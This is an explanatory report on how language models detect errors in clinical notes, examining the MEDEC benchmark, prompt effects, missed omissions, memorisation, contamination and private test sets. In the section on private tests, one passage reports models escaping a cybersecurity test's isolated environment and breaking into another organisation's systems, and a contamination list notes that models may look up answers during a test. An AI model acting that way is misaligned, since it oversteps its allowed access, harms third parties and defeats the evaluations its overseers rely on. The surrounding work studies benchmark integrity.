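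both correct − both wrong = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

On the MS texts, Qwen3-32B's sensitivity and specificity added up to about 113% on average, so it flagged notes with errors about 13 percentage points more often than correct notes. It got both notes right in 22.6% of pairs, so it must have got both wrong in roughly 10%. When it gave the two notes different verdicts, it was right more than twice as often as it was wrong, which suggests a real but small ability to tell them apart.

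F1, a more familiar score, can hide this. It combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are right, so a program that flags every note scores 67% on a set where half the notes contain errors. Gemma 3-4B, a small Google model, flagged 94% of the MS texts and had one of the three highest F1 scores on that set, but it got only 5.5% of the pairs right.

Zhang and Beheshti also required each model to quote the words it flagged as wrong. When a model had flagged both MS texts in a pair, its quotation from the text with the error came from the sentence containing the error 69% of the time on average, compared with 12.6% for a random sentence. In 38% of such pairs, it quoted the relevant sentence from both texts, including the text where that sentence was correct. For example, it might flag *Streptococcus pneumoniae* as the cause of an infection in one text and the correct answer, *Haemophilus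 influenzae*, in the other.

They conclude that models can locate the relevant content but can't judge it. They acknowledge that models may instead be quoting whatever stands out. The planted error is usually a diagnosis, a treatment or an organism, so a model that always flagged the main conclusion would often quote the right sentence without detecting the error.

The study's second prompt was more cautious. Its instructions were to flag only significant errors that the text clearly supports, and to prefer "no error" in ambiguous cases. The effect on the MS texts was large, but mostly on the threshold. The values of d below are calculated from the published rates:

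| Model | Neutral: sensitivity / specificity | d | Cautious: sensitivity / specificity | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 86% / 27% | 0.4 | 52% / 65% | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1-70B (Meta) | 78% / 39% | 0.5 | 26% / 87% | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3-27B (Google) | 94% / 8% | 0.1 | 46% / 63% | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 89% / 18% | 0.3 | 15% / 87% | 0.1 |

Llama 3.1-70B went from flagging most correct texts to missing three quarters of the errors, but its ability to tell correct texts from those with errors hardly changed. The bell-curve model fits these results surprisingly well. They also match the difficulty explanation's prediction that a stricter prompt would replace false alarms with about as many misses.

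There was at least one exception. On the second English set, Llama 3.1-70B flagged almost every note with the neutral prompt, and its both-correct rate ranged from 9.0% to 45.2% across the study's four combinations of prompt and sampling method. A cautious prompt can evidently help a model whose threshold is far too low, as long as it doesn't raise the threshold too much.

The study included no UW notes, so it can't show whether models are worse at telling hospital notes with errors from correct ones. Its results across languages give only a hint of how models handle unfamiliar text. Qwen3-8B flagged 36% of the Chinese notes and 69% of the Japanese ones, and eight of the 15 models changed in a similar way between sets. The kind of text seems to affect how readily a model flags a note, though it doesn't always lead to more false alarms.

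### Why the two studies disagree

Myles and colleagues found that a new prompt made a big difference, while Zhang and Beheshti found that it mostly didn't, partly because they tested different models. Zhang and Beheshti also ran GPT-5 mini on the MS texts, and it got 42.3% of pairs right, far more than any open-weight model. Its other scores imply that, without a specially written prompt, it caught roughly 60% of the errors and cleared more than three quarters of the correct texts, much like Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

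But model strength can't be the whole reason, because both studies tested Qwen3-32B. On the same 597 MS texts, its accuracy was 57% with Zhang and Beheshti's neutral prompt, 58% with their cautious one, and 70.0% with the prompt from GEPA.

The choice of measure doesn't explain this either. The both-correct rate is at least sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is about 40% for a model with 70% accuracy on a balanced set. So with GEPA's prompt, Qwen3-32B must have judged both notes correctly in at least about 40% of pairs, compared with an average of 22.6% in the paired study. GPT-5 must have reached at least about 63%.

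Zhang and Beheshti's cautious prompt warned the model not to invent guidelines or facts that aren't in the note. This warning could keep a model from applying medical knowledge, which is needed to catch most MS errors. GEPA's prompt for GPT-5 was also conservative, but it told the model to correct anything clearly wrong by standard medical knowledge and gave examples of what to leave alone. GEPA also tested many prompts and kept those that scored well, while the cautious prompt was a single attempt.

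The studies may also have differed in how much the models could write before answering. Myles and colleagues allowed about 32,000 tokens (pieces of text) per answer, while Zhang and Beheshti asked for exactly four lines, with three to five sentences of analysis. Even with the original MEDEC prompt, Qwen3-32B had a d of about 0.8 in Myles and colleagues' study, twice its value in Zhang and Beheshti's. At that d, changing only its threshold for flagging a note could have raised its accuracy to about 66%. With the new prompt it reached 70%, so the prompt may also have slightly improved its ability to detect errors, although the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

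Fox and colleagues' work on MEDEC supports the view that simple changes of wording mostly move the model's threshold for flagging a note. They tested a model from OpenAI's GPT family on 300 MEDEC texts with two prompts, which were identical except that in one they also asked whether the note was complete. MEDEC has no notes with missing information, so the extra question gave the model nothing new to find. With that question, the model still flagged more of the texts with errors (96.8% instead of 87.8%) and more of the correct ones (72.9% instead of 52.8%).

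The model's ability to separate texts with errors from correct ones hardly changed between the two prompts. The usual measure is the chance that a randomly chosen text with an error gets a worse score than a randomly chosen correct one, which was about 0.80 with one prompt and 0.81 with the other. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the model would have found about half of the errors, which would be enough to help a doctor but not to replace one.

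These results suggest that the original MEDEC prompt obscured a lot of ability in o1-preview and GPT-5, while most of the smaller open-weight models had little ability to begin with. A low MEDEC score is therefore poor evidence about training data unless someone has first tried to find a good prompt.

### Errors with a definite answer

False alarms are less of a problem when the right answer isn't a matter of opinion. *MedPhysBench* (2026) covers calculations in medical physics, where a program can compute the right answer. Five of the twelve models tested caught at least 96.7% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on at most 4% of the correct calculations. Most of the errors were large, and the models are newer than those in the MEDEC studies, so the results aren't directly comparable. But the study shows that the best current models can check someone else's work without constantly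 flagging errors that aren't there.

Several of the weaker models raised more false alarms, with wrong corrections, when they received a colleague's result without the working. Clinical notes often record a decision without all the reasons for it, which might encourage false alarms in the same way.

Another test checked whether models notice a missing step, which requires knowing that the step belongs there. The calculations in its worksheets left out a correction for distance from the radiation source. Claude Sonnet 5.5 almost always left this correction out of its own calculations. Three of the best models noticed the omission in every worksheet, and three weaker ones mostly missed it.

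### Information that is missing from the note

All the errors in MEDEC and in the paired study are substitutions, in which something wrong replaces something right. Real notes can also leave things out. The note on the pianist, for example, didn't mention the patient's hand pain. Omissions are the most common error in notes drafted by AI "scribes", which listen to a consultation and write it up. In three published audits that Fox and colleagues cite, omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors.

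Fox and colleagues tested whether AI judges can find facts missing from clinical notes. They listed the facts in the transcript of each consultation, made sure that a reference note included them, and then removed one, which might be an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin. They compared 293 of these pairs of notes, with and without the fact, with 202 pairs in which they had added or altered something instead. The judges had the transcript as well as the note, so they always had access to the missing fact.

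The measure was how often a judge gave the faulty note a worse score than its correct counterpart, with ties counted as half, so guessing would score 0.5. The eight versions of the judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when something was added or altered, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when something was missing. The two versions that gave a yes-or-no verdict on both accuracy and completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, and also about 32% of the complete ones.

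Fox and colleagues think this happens because an omission leaves no text to quote. A judge that looks for evidence of an error can quote a wrong dose, but not an allergy that isn't in the note. People may not have this weakness. In another study, doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages caught omissions and factual errors at about the same rate, although that rate was only a quarter to a third.

Rewording the prompt didn't solve the problem. GEPA's best prompt for one type of checker scored 5.2 points higher than the original on the consultations used to select it, but 2.3 points lower on new ones. Repeated votes and different answer formats also helped little. In each case, the judge flagged more or fewer notes without getting much better at choosing which ones to flag.

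Turning one open question into many specific ones did help. In one system, a model first lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note. It then checks whether each fact is in the note, and flags the note if a critical one is missing. The system caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete notes.

The second method came from one of GEPA's prompts, which included an instruction to list the facts first. Fox and colleagues had run this prompt without giving the model room to reason, and the model caught 23.0% of the omissions, with false alarms on 21.9% of the complete notes. With a larger allowance for reasoning and a new threshold, it caught 36.9% with 6.2% false alarms. The model's weights and prompt were the same both times, so more training text can't have caused the improvement.

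Both methods still missed most omissions. They were weakest when the fact missing from one section appeared elsewhere in the note, as when the examination section leaves out a finding that the conclusion relies on. The GEPA prompt caught 4 of 57 such cases, and the system that checks each fact caught none.

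## What a private test set can show about memorisation

A model can't remember test items it never trained on, so memory cannot explain a good score on them. The UW notes in MEDEC meet this condition because the hospitals had kept them private. Ben Abacha and colleagues cited o1-preview's drop in score on these notes, which came mostly from false alarms, as a sign of what the model had lacked in pretraining. That inference is much less secure than ruling out memory as the cause of a good score, because a score on private notes can be lower for several reasons.

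### High and low scores on private items

Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 75% of the UW notes correctly. It can't have remembered the answers, so it must have had some ability to check notes, roughly as much as the two doctors showed on the same subset. The same is true of GPT-5, which scored 72.9% on these notes after software rewrote its prompt.

Privacy doesn't rule out every kind of unearned help, though. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort contamination by the precautions that fail to stop it. They conclude that keeping a test private stops only one type out of five, the presence of the items themselves in the training data. The other four can affect private tests too:

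- The training data may contain the sources of the items. A private set of genetics cases offers little protection if its makers took the cases from published reports.
- The training data may contain the outcome, if the items ask for a prediction and the model trained on text from after the event.
- The training data may contain so many items with the same pattern that a model can answer new ones without the intended reasoning.
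- The model may find the answers during the test, on the web or in files that the testers left within reach.

None of these is an obvious problem for the UW notes. The hospitals hadn't published the records, the task doesn't involve predicting later events, and MEDEC has no UW training texts from which a model could learn the students' habits.

A low private score is harder to interpret. The gap between a model's two scores has three possible parts:

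public score − private score = M + U + D

M is the number of points that memory adds to the public score. U is the number of points the model loses because the private documents are an unfamiliar kind. D is the number of points it loses because the private items are harder, and is negative if they are easier. Many combinations of M, U and D add up to o1-preview's gap of 15 points.

What the gap means depends on which part is largest. If it's M, o1-preview's 73% on the exam texts overstates its ability, and the model was never much good at error checking. If it's U, the 73% reflects its real ability, and the model needs more practice with hospital prose. If it's D, we can't learn anything about training from the gap. Only U supports the claim that models lack experience with clinical notes.

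### How the exam texts and hospital notes differ

Ben Abacha and colleagues didn't design MEDEC to measure memorisation. They used two ways of planting errors mainly to make the errors more varied, and the subsets ended up differing in almost everything:

| Difference | MS | UW | Probable effect on UW scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Exam questions from public websites | Private hospital records | Lower, if models remember exam answers |
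| Style | Edited prose | Summaries by hospital staff | Lower for models, perhaps higher for doctors |
| Planted error | A wrong answer option | A term that a medical student swapped for a similar one | Unclear |
| Knowledge needed | Usually medical facts | Sometimes only a comparison with the rest of the note | Higher |
| Texts labelled correct | Annotators checked the exam answer | The staff's own mistakes may remain | Lower |

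These effects work in both directions, and nobody has measured them separately.

### The doctors as a comparison group

Doctors offer a way to estimate D, since their scores don't depend on any model's training data. The usual method is called difference in differences. It subtracts the doctors' change between the subsets from the model's change:

adjusted change = (model's UW − model's MS) − (doctors' UW − doctors' MS)

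On average, the two doctors were 1.52 points more accurate at flagging errors on the UW notes than on the MS texts. For o1-preview the adjusted change is therefore −15.24 − 1.52 = −16.76 points, and for Claude it is 7.50 − 1.52 = +5.98. The table also gives the result with each doctor alone as the control:

| Model | Change from MS to UW | Adjusted, Doctor 1 | Adjusted, Doctor 2 | Adjusted, average |
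|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | −15.2 | −9.9 | −23.6 | −16.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +7.5 | +12.8 | −0.8 | +6.0 |

Taken at face value, this calculation shows that the UW notes were no harder than the MS texts, so difficulty can't explain o1-preview's drop. M and U remain possible explanations, and the calculation can't separate them.

The doctors are also a very weak control. Doctor 1 did worse on the UW notes and Doctor 2 did better, so the size of the adjustment depends heavily on the choice of doctor. For finding the sentence with the error, even the direction of the adjustment depends on that choice, because o1-preview's change was 28 points worse than Doctor 2's but 14 points better than Doctor 1's.

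Each doctor read only part of the test. The published percentages are consistent with Doctor 1 reading 79 UW notes and Doctor 2 reading 101, or possibly twice as many. With 79 notes, the standard error of Doctor 1's UW score is about 4.8 points, so the 5.3-point drop could easily be chance. Two people are also too few to represent doctors in general. The usual 95% confidence interval for the average doctor's change, calculated from these two, is 1.5 ± 87 points, which is consistent with almost any change.

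The subtraction also assumes that a harder subset would lower a doctor's score and a model's score by the same number of points. That is doubtful, since a tired doctor may overlook a contradiction between two distant sentences that a model would detect. The doctors may also have seen the exam questions before, because the questions come from websites that medical students use for revision.

Claude may be a better comparison for o1-preview than the doctors are. Claude processed every note, presumably had a similar chance to memorise exam questions, and should have had no more access to the hospitals' records, yet its score rose. o1-preview's drop therefore probably comes from a difference between the two models, and the obvious candidate is how readily each one flags a note.

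*ConStat* (2024) extends this idea to a set of reference models. It uses their scores to fit a curve that predicts a model's score on the public benchmark from its score on another benchmark, then checks whether a suspect model scores higher than predicted. This would be difficult with MEDEC because the reference models should not have trained on the public items. The exam questions behind the MS texts have been online since 2020 or earlier, so almost any model good enough to serve as a reference may have trained on them.

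### What a memorised exam answer is worth

A model that had memorised the exam answer about the newborn with a broken collarbone could get both versions of the text right without having learned how such fractures heal. It could accept the version in which staff pin the baby's sleeve to his shirt, flag the version with surgery and write the right correction. But the text no longer includes a question, so the model would first have to recognise the story and work out which sentence contains the answer. It would also have to judge the other sentences correct, since the instruction is to check every one.

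A simple calculation shows how much memory it would take to explain o1-preview's gap. Suppose a model remembers the answers to a share m of the MS texts and judges all of those correctly, and is as accurate on the rest as on the UW notes. Then

MS score = m + (1 − m) × UW score.

For o1-preview, m is (72.9 − 57.6) / (100 − 57.6) = 36%, so memorising about a third of the exam answers would be enough to explain the whole gap. For Claude, m would be −30%, which is impossible. If memory raised Claude's score on the exam texts at all, something else lowered it by more.

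*Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering* (Liu, Liu and Wright, 2026) reports that o1-preview correctly answered 1,210 of the 1,273 questions in MedQA's test set, or 95%. In MEDEC, the same model wrongly flagged at least 139 of the 286 correct MS texts as containing errors. Each of the 286 texts contains the right exam answer, which o1-preview would probably have picked if the question had been multiple choice. Memorised answers can therefore have determined its verdict on at most about half of the correct texts. Whether o1-preview had memorised the answers or could work them out, it often failed to use them when it judged a finished text.

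These figures also come closest to directly measuring the shortfall that the exposure explanation is meant to explain. The same model scored 95% on exam questions and 73% at flagging errors in texts made from such questions, although guessing would score only 25% on four-option questions and about 50% on flagging. MEDEC may use different MedQA questions from those Liu and colleagues tested, but a lack of medical knowledge can hardly explain a drop this large.

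*MedicalAgentsBench for complex medical reasoning* (2026) reports a direct test for memorised questions, in which a model receives the first half of a medical question and must write the second half. The median similarity to the real text was only 20% to 25% for OpenAI's models, and higher for several open models, including DeepSeek-R1. If memorising exam questions helped much with MEDEC, DeepSeek-R1 should have done well on it, but its accuracy at flagging errors was 51.7%, close to chance.

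A low similarity doesn't prove that a model never trained on the question, since it may have retained the answer but not the wording. Looser tests give much higher figures. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, six leading models had to fill in hidden parts of 513 questions from MMLU, a general exam collection, and showed signs of having memorised 72.5% of them on average. But a model can sometimes fill such gaps by reasoning. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical benchmarks, treats reconstruction as only a rough indicator of memory because the answer options alone can be enough to infer the question.

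### After the labelled exam texts became public

Memorising exam answers can raise a model's MS score indirectly. Since MEDEC was released, anyone has been able to download the MS texts with their labels and corrections, so a model trained on the test file could learn directly which texts contain an error, which sentence is wrong and what to write instead. Using the 2,189 training texts is legitimate, but it could also raise scores on the test texts by teaching a model their style, as the reworded duplicates did in the experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues.

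Public test items do appear in medical training data. *Small aggregate accuracy changes conceal substantial item-level correctness turnover after fine-tuning* (2026) describes how researchers checked 30,058 candidate training examples against ten public medical test sets and removed 4,015 (13.4%) that overlapped. Only 188 of those were exact copies. The rest shared a run of 13 words or word pieces with a test question, so a search for exact matches would have missed them.

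If later models had been trained on the MS labels, their scores should have risen on the MS texts but not on the UW notes. In the results from Myles and colleagues, however, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did no better on the MS texts than o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, respectively. GPT-5's large gain from a rewritten prompt would also be odd if the model had memorised the labels.

It is unclear whether memorisation raises newer models' scores, and outside researchers mostly can't find out with the data they use. Zhang and Beheshti used only the public MS texts from MEDEC, as did Warner and colleagues. If a model released in 2027 scores 95% on those texts, someone will have to test it on the private UW notes before anyone can tell how much memorisation contributed to the score.

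### Newly written twins of public tests

The best way to isolate M is to make U and D as small as possible. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls the remaining difference the *inflation gap*:

inflation gap = score on public items − score on matched unpublished items

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, built such a comparison for GSM8k, a public collection of school arithmetic problems. They had people write 1,205 new problems of the same type, called GSM1k, without any help from language models. They matched the number of steps in each solution and the size of the answers, and then checked the match in three ways:

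- Nineteen people tried to pick out the one new problem in a group of five. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, and guessing would give 20%.
- Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 of the old problems and 4.36 of the new ones.
- Two models trained only on data from before 2021, the year GSM8k came out, scored about the same on both sets.

Because the sets are so closely matched, memorisation is the most likely cause of a large gap in accuracy. The worst models were 8% less accurate on the new problems, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at nearly every size. The leading models showed almost no gap. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8k's text also tended to have larger gaps, as one would expect if they had memorised some of it. Phi-2 was 6% less accurate on the new problems but still solved more than half of them.

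Memorisation can affect scores more in other subjects. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a gap of up to 16 points between scores on a public question-answering test and a matched counterpart, about as large as o1-preview's gap on MEDEC. It also warns that tests can differ in difficulty even after formal matching. The MS texts have no matched counterpart. *MedErrBench* has a similar format, but its English part comes mostly from the same exam collection as the MS texts.

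### Items from after a model's training

A cheaper option is to use documents that didn't exist when the model was trained. *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) turned case reports from the first half of 2025 into 6,605 questions about 1,407 patients, and 239 doctors checked the results. In a pilot study, GPT-5 got 45.0% of older cases right, but scored nearly ten percentage points lower on cases from after its training data ended.

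That fall may be due to memorisation, to changes in medicine, or to both. A model whose training ended in 2024 can't know a treatment guideline from 2025, and will get a question about it wrong even if it never memorised a case. LiveClin mentions both causes but doesn't separate them.

Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect in *LiveMedBench*, a set of 2,756 cases they collected from online medical communities. Of 38 models, 32 scored lower on cases from after their training than on the full set, by at most 4.0 points. The full set includes the later cases, so this comparison somewhat understates the difference between earlier and later cases.

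They also tried to find out why scores fell, by letting models look up medical information for cases from January 2026:

| Model | All cases | January 2026 | January 2026, with lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 39.2% | 36.8% | 37.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 22.5% | 16.2% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.5% | 8.7% | 15.5% |

Consulting a medical reference brought Qwen3-14B back to its usual score and closed most of the gap for GLM-4.5. A reference can't supply the memory of an old case, so these models probably lacked current knowledge. But Yan and colleagues didn't report how much lookup helps on older cases. If it helps equally there, we can't infer much from the recovery about why the new cases were harder.

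The age of the notes can't explain the UW results in this way. The notes date from 2009 to 2021, so their treatments are more likely to be outdated than too new relative to a model's training text.

### Altered exam questions

Researchers can also change a familiar question so that the memorised answer is no longer correct. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the right option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers", and a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. All six models scored lower on the altered questions than on the originals. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4% and Llama 3.3-70B from 80.9% to 42.6%.

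Bedi and colleagues see this as evidence that models match patterns instead of reasoning. But the change also makes the questions harder because candidates must reject every option, whereas they can usually answer the original by recognising one good option. No doctors took the altered test, so it's unclear how much human scores would have fallen.

Rejecting a plausible treatment without seeing the right one is similar to error checking, so the drops may come partly from the same weakness that MEDEC measures. If so, they would be a poor measure of memorisation but would give some support to the idea that judging answers is harder for models than picking them.

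*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (2025) compares models with doctors on new questions, written so that a familiar line of thought leads to the wrong answer. Models including o1, Claude and DeepSeek did poorly compared with the doctors. This is good evidence that familiar patterns of reasoning can lead a model to wrong answers, but because the researchers designed the questions to exploit this weakness, the results can't show how often it matters in ordinary notes.

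### Holding back part of a collection

An organiser can also publish part of a collection, keep the rest on restricted servers and report only the scores, as ARC Prize does with some of its ARC-AGI-3 games. If the organiser divides the items at random, the two parts should be equally hard and equally familiar in style.

*MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of how well models use software tools, has 500 public and 500 private tasks. Most models scored higher on the public tasks. The gap between public and private scores ranged from −0.8 to +9.6 points and averaged 8.4 points for OpenAI's models. The researchers treat these gaps as a reason to look more closely, not as direct evidence of memorisation.

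*GIM* (2026), which tests tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, gave a more reassuring result. Across 47 model configurations, ability estimates from public and private items were almost the same (correlation about 0.97), and no model stood out as better on the public items. But this comparison might not reveal a boost that all the models shared, because such methods often estimate each item's difficulty from the same models' answers. Public items that every model remembered would then look easy.

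For MEDEC, the equivalent would have been to publish half of either the exam-style texts or the hospital notes and hold back the other half. Instead, all the exam texts are public and all the hospital notes are restricted, so the effect of access can't be separated from the effect of document type.

### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of models' programming ability for a time. It has 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects, and a model completes a task if its fix passes hidden tests. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites memorised solutions and faulty tests as the reasons.

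To look for memorised solutions, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the task descriptions. In one case, Gemini received only the task's ID number and returned the pattern used in the fix, along with the line numbers.

At least six engineers checked each of 138 tasks for faulty tests, all of them tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). The most common fault was tests that rejected correct fixes for not matching a detail missing from the task description, such as the name of a function. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because OpenAI chose tasks on which o3 struggled. But those 82 tasks alone are 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the best published score, 80.9%, left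 only about 95 tasks unsolved.

The two problems make each other worse. If a test requires a name that the task doesn't mention, a model can pass only by guessing or remembering that name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it mentioned the software version in which the project's developers had added the required setting. Once models have solved most of the fair tasks, a higher score may mainly reflect better memory.

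OpenAI moved to SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning found fewer and milder cases of memorisation. It also called for more tests that experts write privately. Bug fixes are an extreme example, because the full solution is usually online next to the problem. For the MS texts, only the exam answers were online before 2024.

### Uncorrected faults in medical exam questions

Exam-based tests have faulty items too. Liu and colleagues traced the 63 MedQA questions that o1-preview got wrong back to the websites they came from, and found that 26 of them (41%) were faulty. Fourteen needed a picture that MedQA doesn't include, and the other twelve were ambiguous questions that the websites had since corrected but MedQA had not.

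One of the ambiguous questions describes an infant with a heart murmur and asks for the underlying cause. The original description fits two of the options, a missing piece of chromosome 22 and the mother's drinking during pregnancy. The website later added that the infant's muscles went into spasm during a blood pressure reading, which points to the missing piece of chromosome 22.

Liu and colleagues checked only the questions that o1-preview got wrong, so there may be more faults among the other 1,210. If a model gives the expected answer to a question that nobody could answer from the text, memorisation is one possible reason, as it was for the impossible programming tasks.

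The annotators of the MS texts removed questions that were ambiguous or lacked information, which should have excluded most questions with missing pictures, but subtle ambiguities are easier to miss. Another of the twelve questions concerns a 78-year-old woman with dementia and bacteria in her urine. The expected answer is not to treat her. In MedQA's version, her recent forgetfulness could be a sign of infection, which would call for an antibiotic. If a text in MEDEC said that she needed no treatment, it would count as correct, but a careful checker might well flag it as an error.

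Such cases probably account for only a few of o1-preview's false alarms. The 26 known faults are 2% of MedQA's test set, whereas o1-preview flagged about half of the correct MS texts. Models also rarely detect such faults. Both o1-preview and o3-mini identified none of the 26, and GPT-5.2 identified six.

### The costs of keeping a test private

Liu and colleagues could find these faults only because MedQA is public. Nobody can check the UW labels without signing a data usage agreement, and all the examples that Ben Abacha and colleagues print come from the MS texts, so readers have to trust that the students' errors are real and that the other notes are correct.

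A usage agreement is a reasonable compromise because it lets approved researchers inspect the notes. Myles and colleagues, at a different university, used the UW notes under such an agreement. Test makers can also promise to publish the test later. Zhang and colleagues committed to releasing GSM1k by June 2025, or sooner if three unrelated open models reached 95% on it. Hospitals can't make that promise about patient records, but they could pay outside doctors to relabel a sample, then publish how often the labels agreed.

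Private sets also tend to be small. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n notes is √(p(1 − p)/n), and 1.96 standard errors on either side give the usual 95% interval:

| Model | Subset | Notes | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | UW | 328 | 57.6% | 52.3% to 63.0% |
| o1-preview | MS | 597 | 72.9% | 69.3% to 76.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | UW | 328 | 75.0% | 70.3% to 79.7% |

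o1-preview's gap of 15.2 points has a margin of about 6.4 points, so it's too large to be chance. Sensitivity and specificity on the UW notes are even less certain, because each depends on only 164 notes.

Researchers would need about 2,350 notes to measure o1-preview's UW accuracy to within two percentage points. The hospitals' database contained 17,453 documents of the right type, so the main difficulty is the labour of planting the errors and checking each note by hand.

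Private items can also leak. To test a commercial model, researchers normally send the items to the developer's servers, as Myles and colleagues did with models from four companies. Zhang and colleagues thought that developers typically don't train on such data, but as a precaution they held back some finished problems from GSM1k. If a later model does much better on the problems they sent than on the ones they held back, a leak is likely. A leak of the UW notes would do limited harm, because the prompts don't contain the answers. A model could learn from them how hospital notes are written, but not which notes have a planted error.

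A model developer's staff may also have access to a private test set. Microsoft employees helped to create MEDEC, and Microsoft makes Phi-3, one of the models in the study. Phi-3 evidently gained nothing from this connection, since it flagged errors with an accuracy of only 52.8%, but it would be better for the test maker to have no stake in the models.

Another risk is that a model with web access could look up the labelled MS texts during a test. Isolation usually prevents this, but it can fail. Angulo and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which models escaped from the closed environment of a cybersecurity test and broke into another organisation's systems. Investigators disagree about whether the models reached an answer key.

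Hospitals can avoid most of these leaks by running open-weight models offline on their own computers. They can't do this with GPT or Claude models, whose UW and MS scores differ most, unless the developer agrees to install one inside the hospital's network.

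## How much clinical text training lacks, and what adding it does

The exposure explanation assumes that the models' training data included very few hospital notes, and that more would have helped. Most developers don't publish their training data, so it is hard to check how rare the notes were. Whether more would help is easier to test, because some models have had extra training on medical text, on hospital records or on error checking itself.

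### Why hospital notes are rarely online

In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) restricts what hospitals, insurers and their contractors can do with records that identify a patient, so a hospital can't simply put its notes on the web. The restrictions no longer apply once a record doesn't identify anyone. A hospital can meet this standard by removing 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, phone numbers and exact dates, or by having an expert confirm that the risk of recognising a patient is very small.

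Identifiers are harder to remove from a note than from a table of test results, because a doctor might mention in a note that the patient coaches the local football team. Hospitals that share notes therefore usually require a data use agreement, a contract that limits who can use the notes and for what. The UW subset of MEDEC has such an agreement.

The MIMIC notes, which come from a Boston hospital, are the best-known collection of clinical notes for research. Patient identifiers have been removed, but users must still complete a course on research with human subjects and agree not to share the notes, so a developer's web crawler can't collect them. Researchers who build specialised medical models often use the notes, and *Algorithmic Bias, Generalist Models, and Clinical Medicine* (2023) describes extra pretraining on MIMIC notes and PubMed abstracts as typical.

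*Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) describes a newer use of MIMIC, in which researchers turned patients' notes into questions about what would happen next, took the answers from later notes, and trained a model on these questions and answers. A similar method might find real errors to train on, such as a diagnosis that a later note overturns, so no one would have to plant errors in the notes.

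Some public text is fairly close to a hospital note. Journals publish case reports, exam websites publish vignettes, and the site MTSamples has several thousand sample transcriptions of dictated notes. Patients can also post their own notes online. But case reports are polished and favour unusual patients, and a typist's transcription of a dictated note usually has fuller sentences than "Imp gout. Colch".

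### What developers disclose

The claim that the leading commercial models were trained on few hospital notes is an inference. The most direct evidence comes from Jia and colleagues, who searched only one open collection of training text, Dolma, for hospital abbreviations and didn't count the notes themselves.

We also can't infer from privacy law that a model saw no clinical notes in training, because a hospital can legally license notes without identifiers to a developer, who may never announce it. Developers can also pay doctors to write notes or correct faulty ones. Even a small number might matter, since about 5,000 examples were enough to remove most of the self-correction weakness that Tsui studied. Zhang and Beheshti point out that the training data of GPT-5 mini and the open-weight models they tested is undisclosed, although the open models' documentation allows some checking.

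GPT-5 had therefore probably not trained on the UW notes. The claim that it had trained on hardly any hospital notes is much less certain.

Developers of medical models disclose a little more. According to Ma and colleagues, who built MedErrBench, Google trained its MedGemma models on medical text, medical questions, health records and images, while the developers of HuatuoGPT used medical exam questions. But "health records" can mean coded tables as well as notes, so we can't tell from this how much text from hospital notes MedGemma was trained on.

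Google released a successor, MedGemma 2, on 3 December 2026, too late for any of the error-checking studies discussed here to include it. Hughes (2026), in *Google deepens clinical AI push with new open model for developers*, reports that Google trained it to interpret electronic health records and medical literature. Developers can use it to build tools that run on a server or an offline device (Mohta and Golden, 2026, *Introducing MedGemma 2*).

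### Medical models and their general counterparts

Five of the 15 open-weight models in the paired study by Zhang and Beheshti had extra medical training, and each of the five has a general counterpart of similar size. The table gives each model's average both-correct rate on the four test sets. The last column, calculated from the published averages, shows how much more often the model flagged notes with an error than correct notes.

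| Model | Both-correct rate | Difference in flagging |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-27B | 10.2% | 6 points |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 23.1% | 17 points |
| Gemma 3-4B | 4.6% | 1 point |
| MedGemma 4B (medical) | 15.0% | 5 points |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 20.0% | 15 points |
| UltraMedical 70B (medical) | 25.7% | 21 points |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 14.6% | 5 points |
| UltraMedical 8B (medical) | 20.0% | 8 points |
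| Phi-4-mini | 12.7% | 5 points |
| MediPhi 4B (medical) | 10.7% | 3 points |

The medical model did better in four of the five pairs, and UltraMedical 8B matched a general model almost nine times its size. MediPhi was the exception, but Microsoft built it from an older model than Phi-4-mini, so that pair doesn't isolate the effect of medical training.

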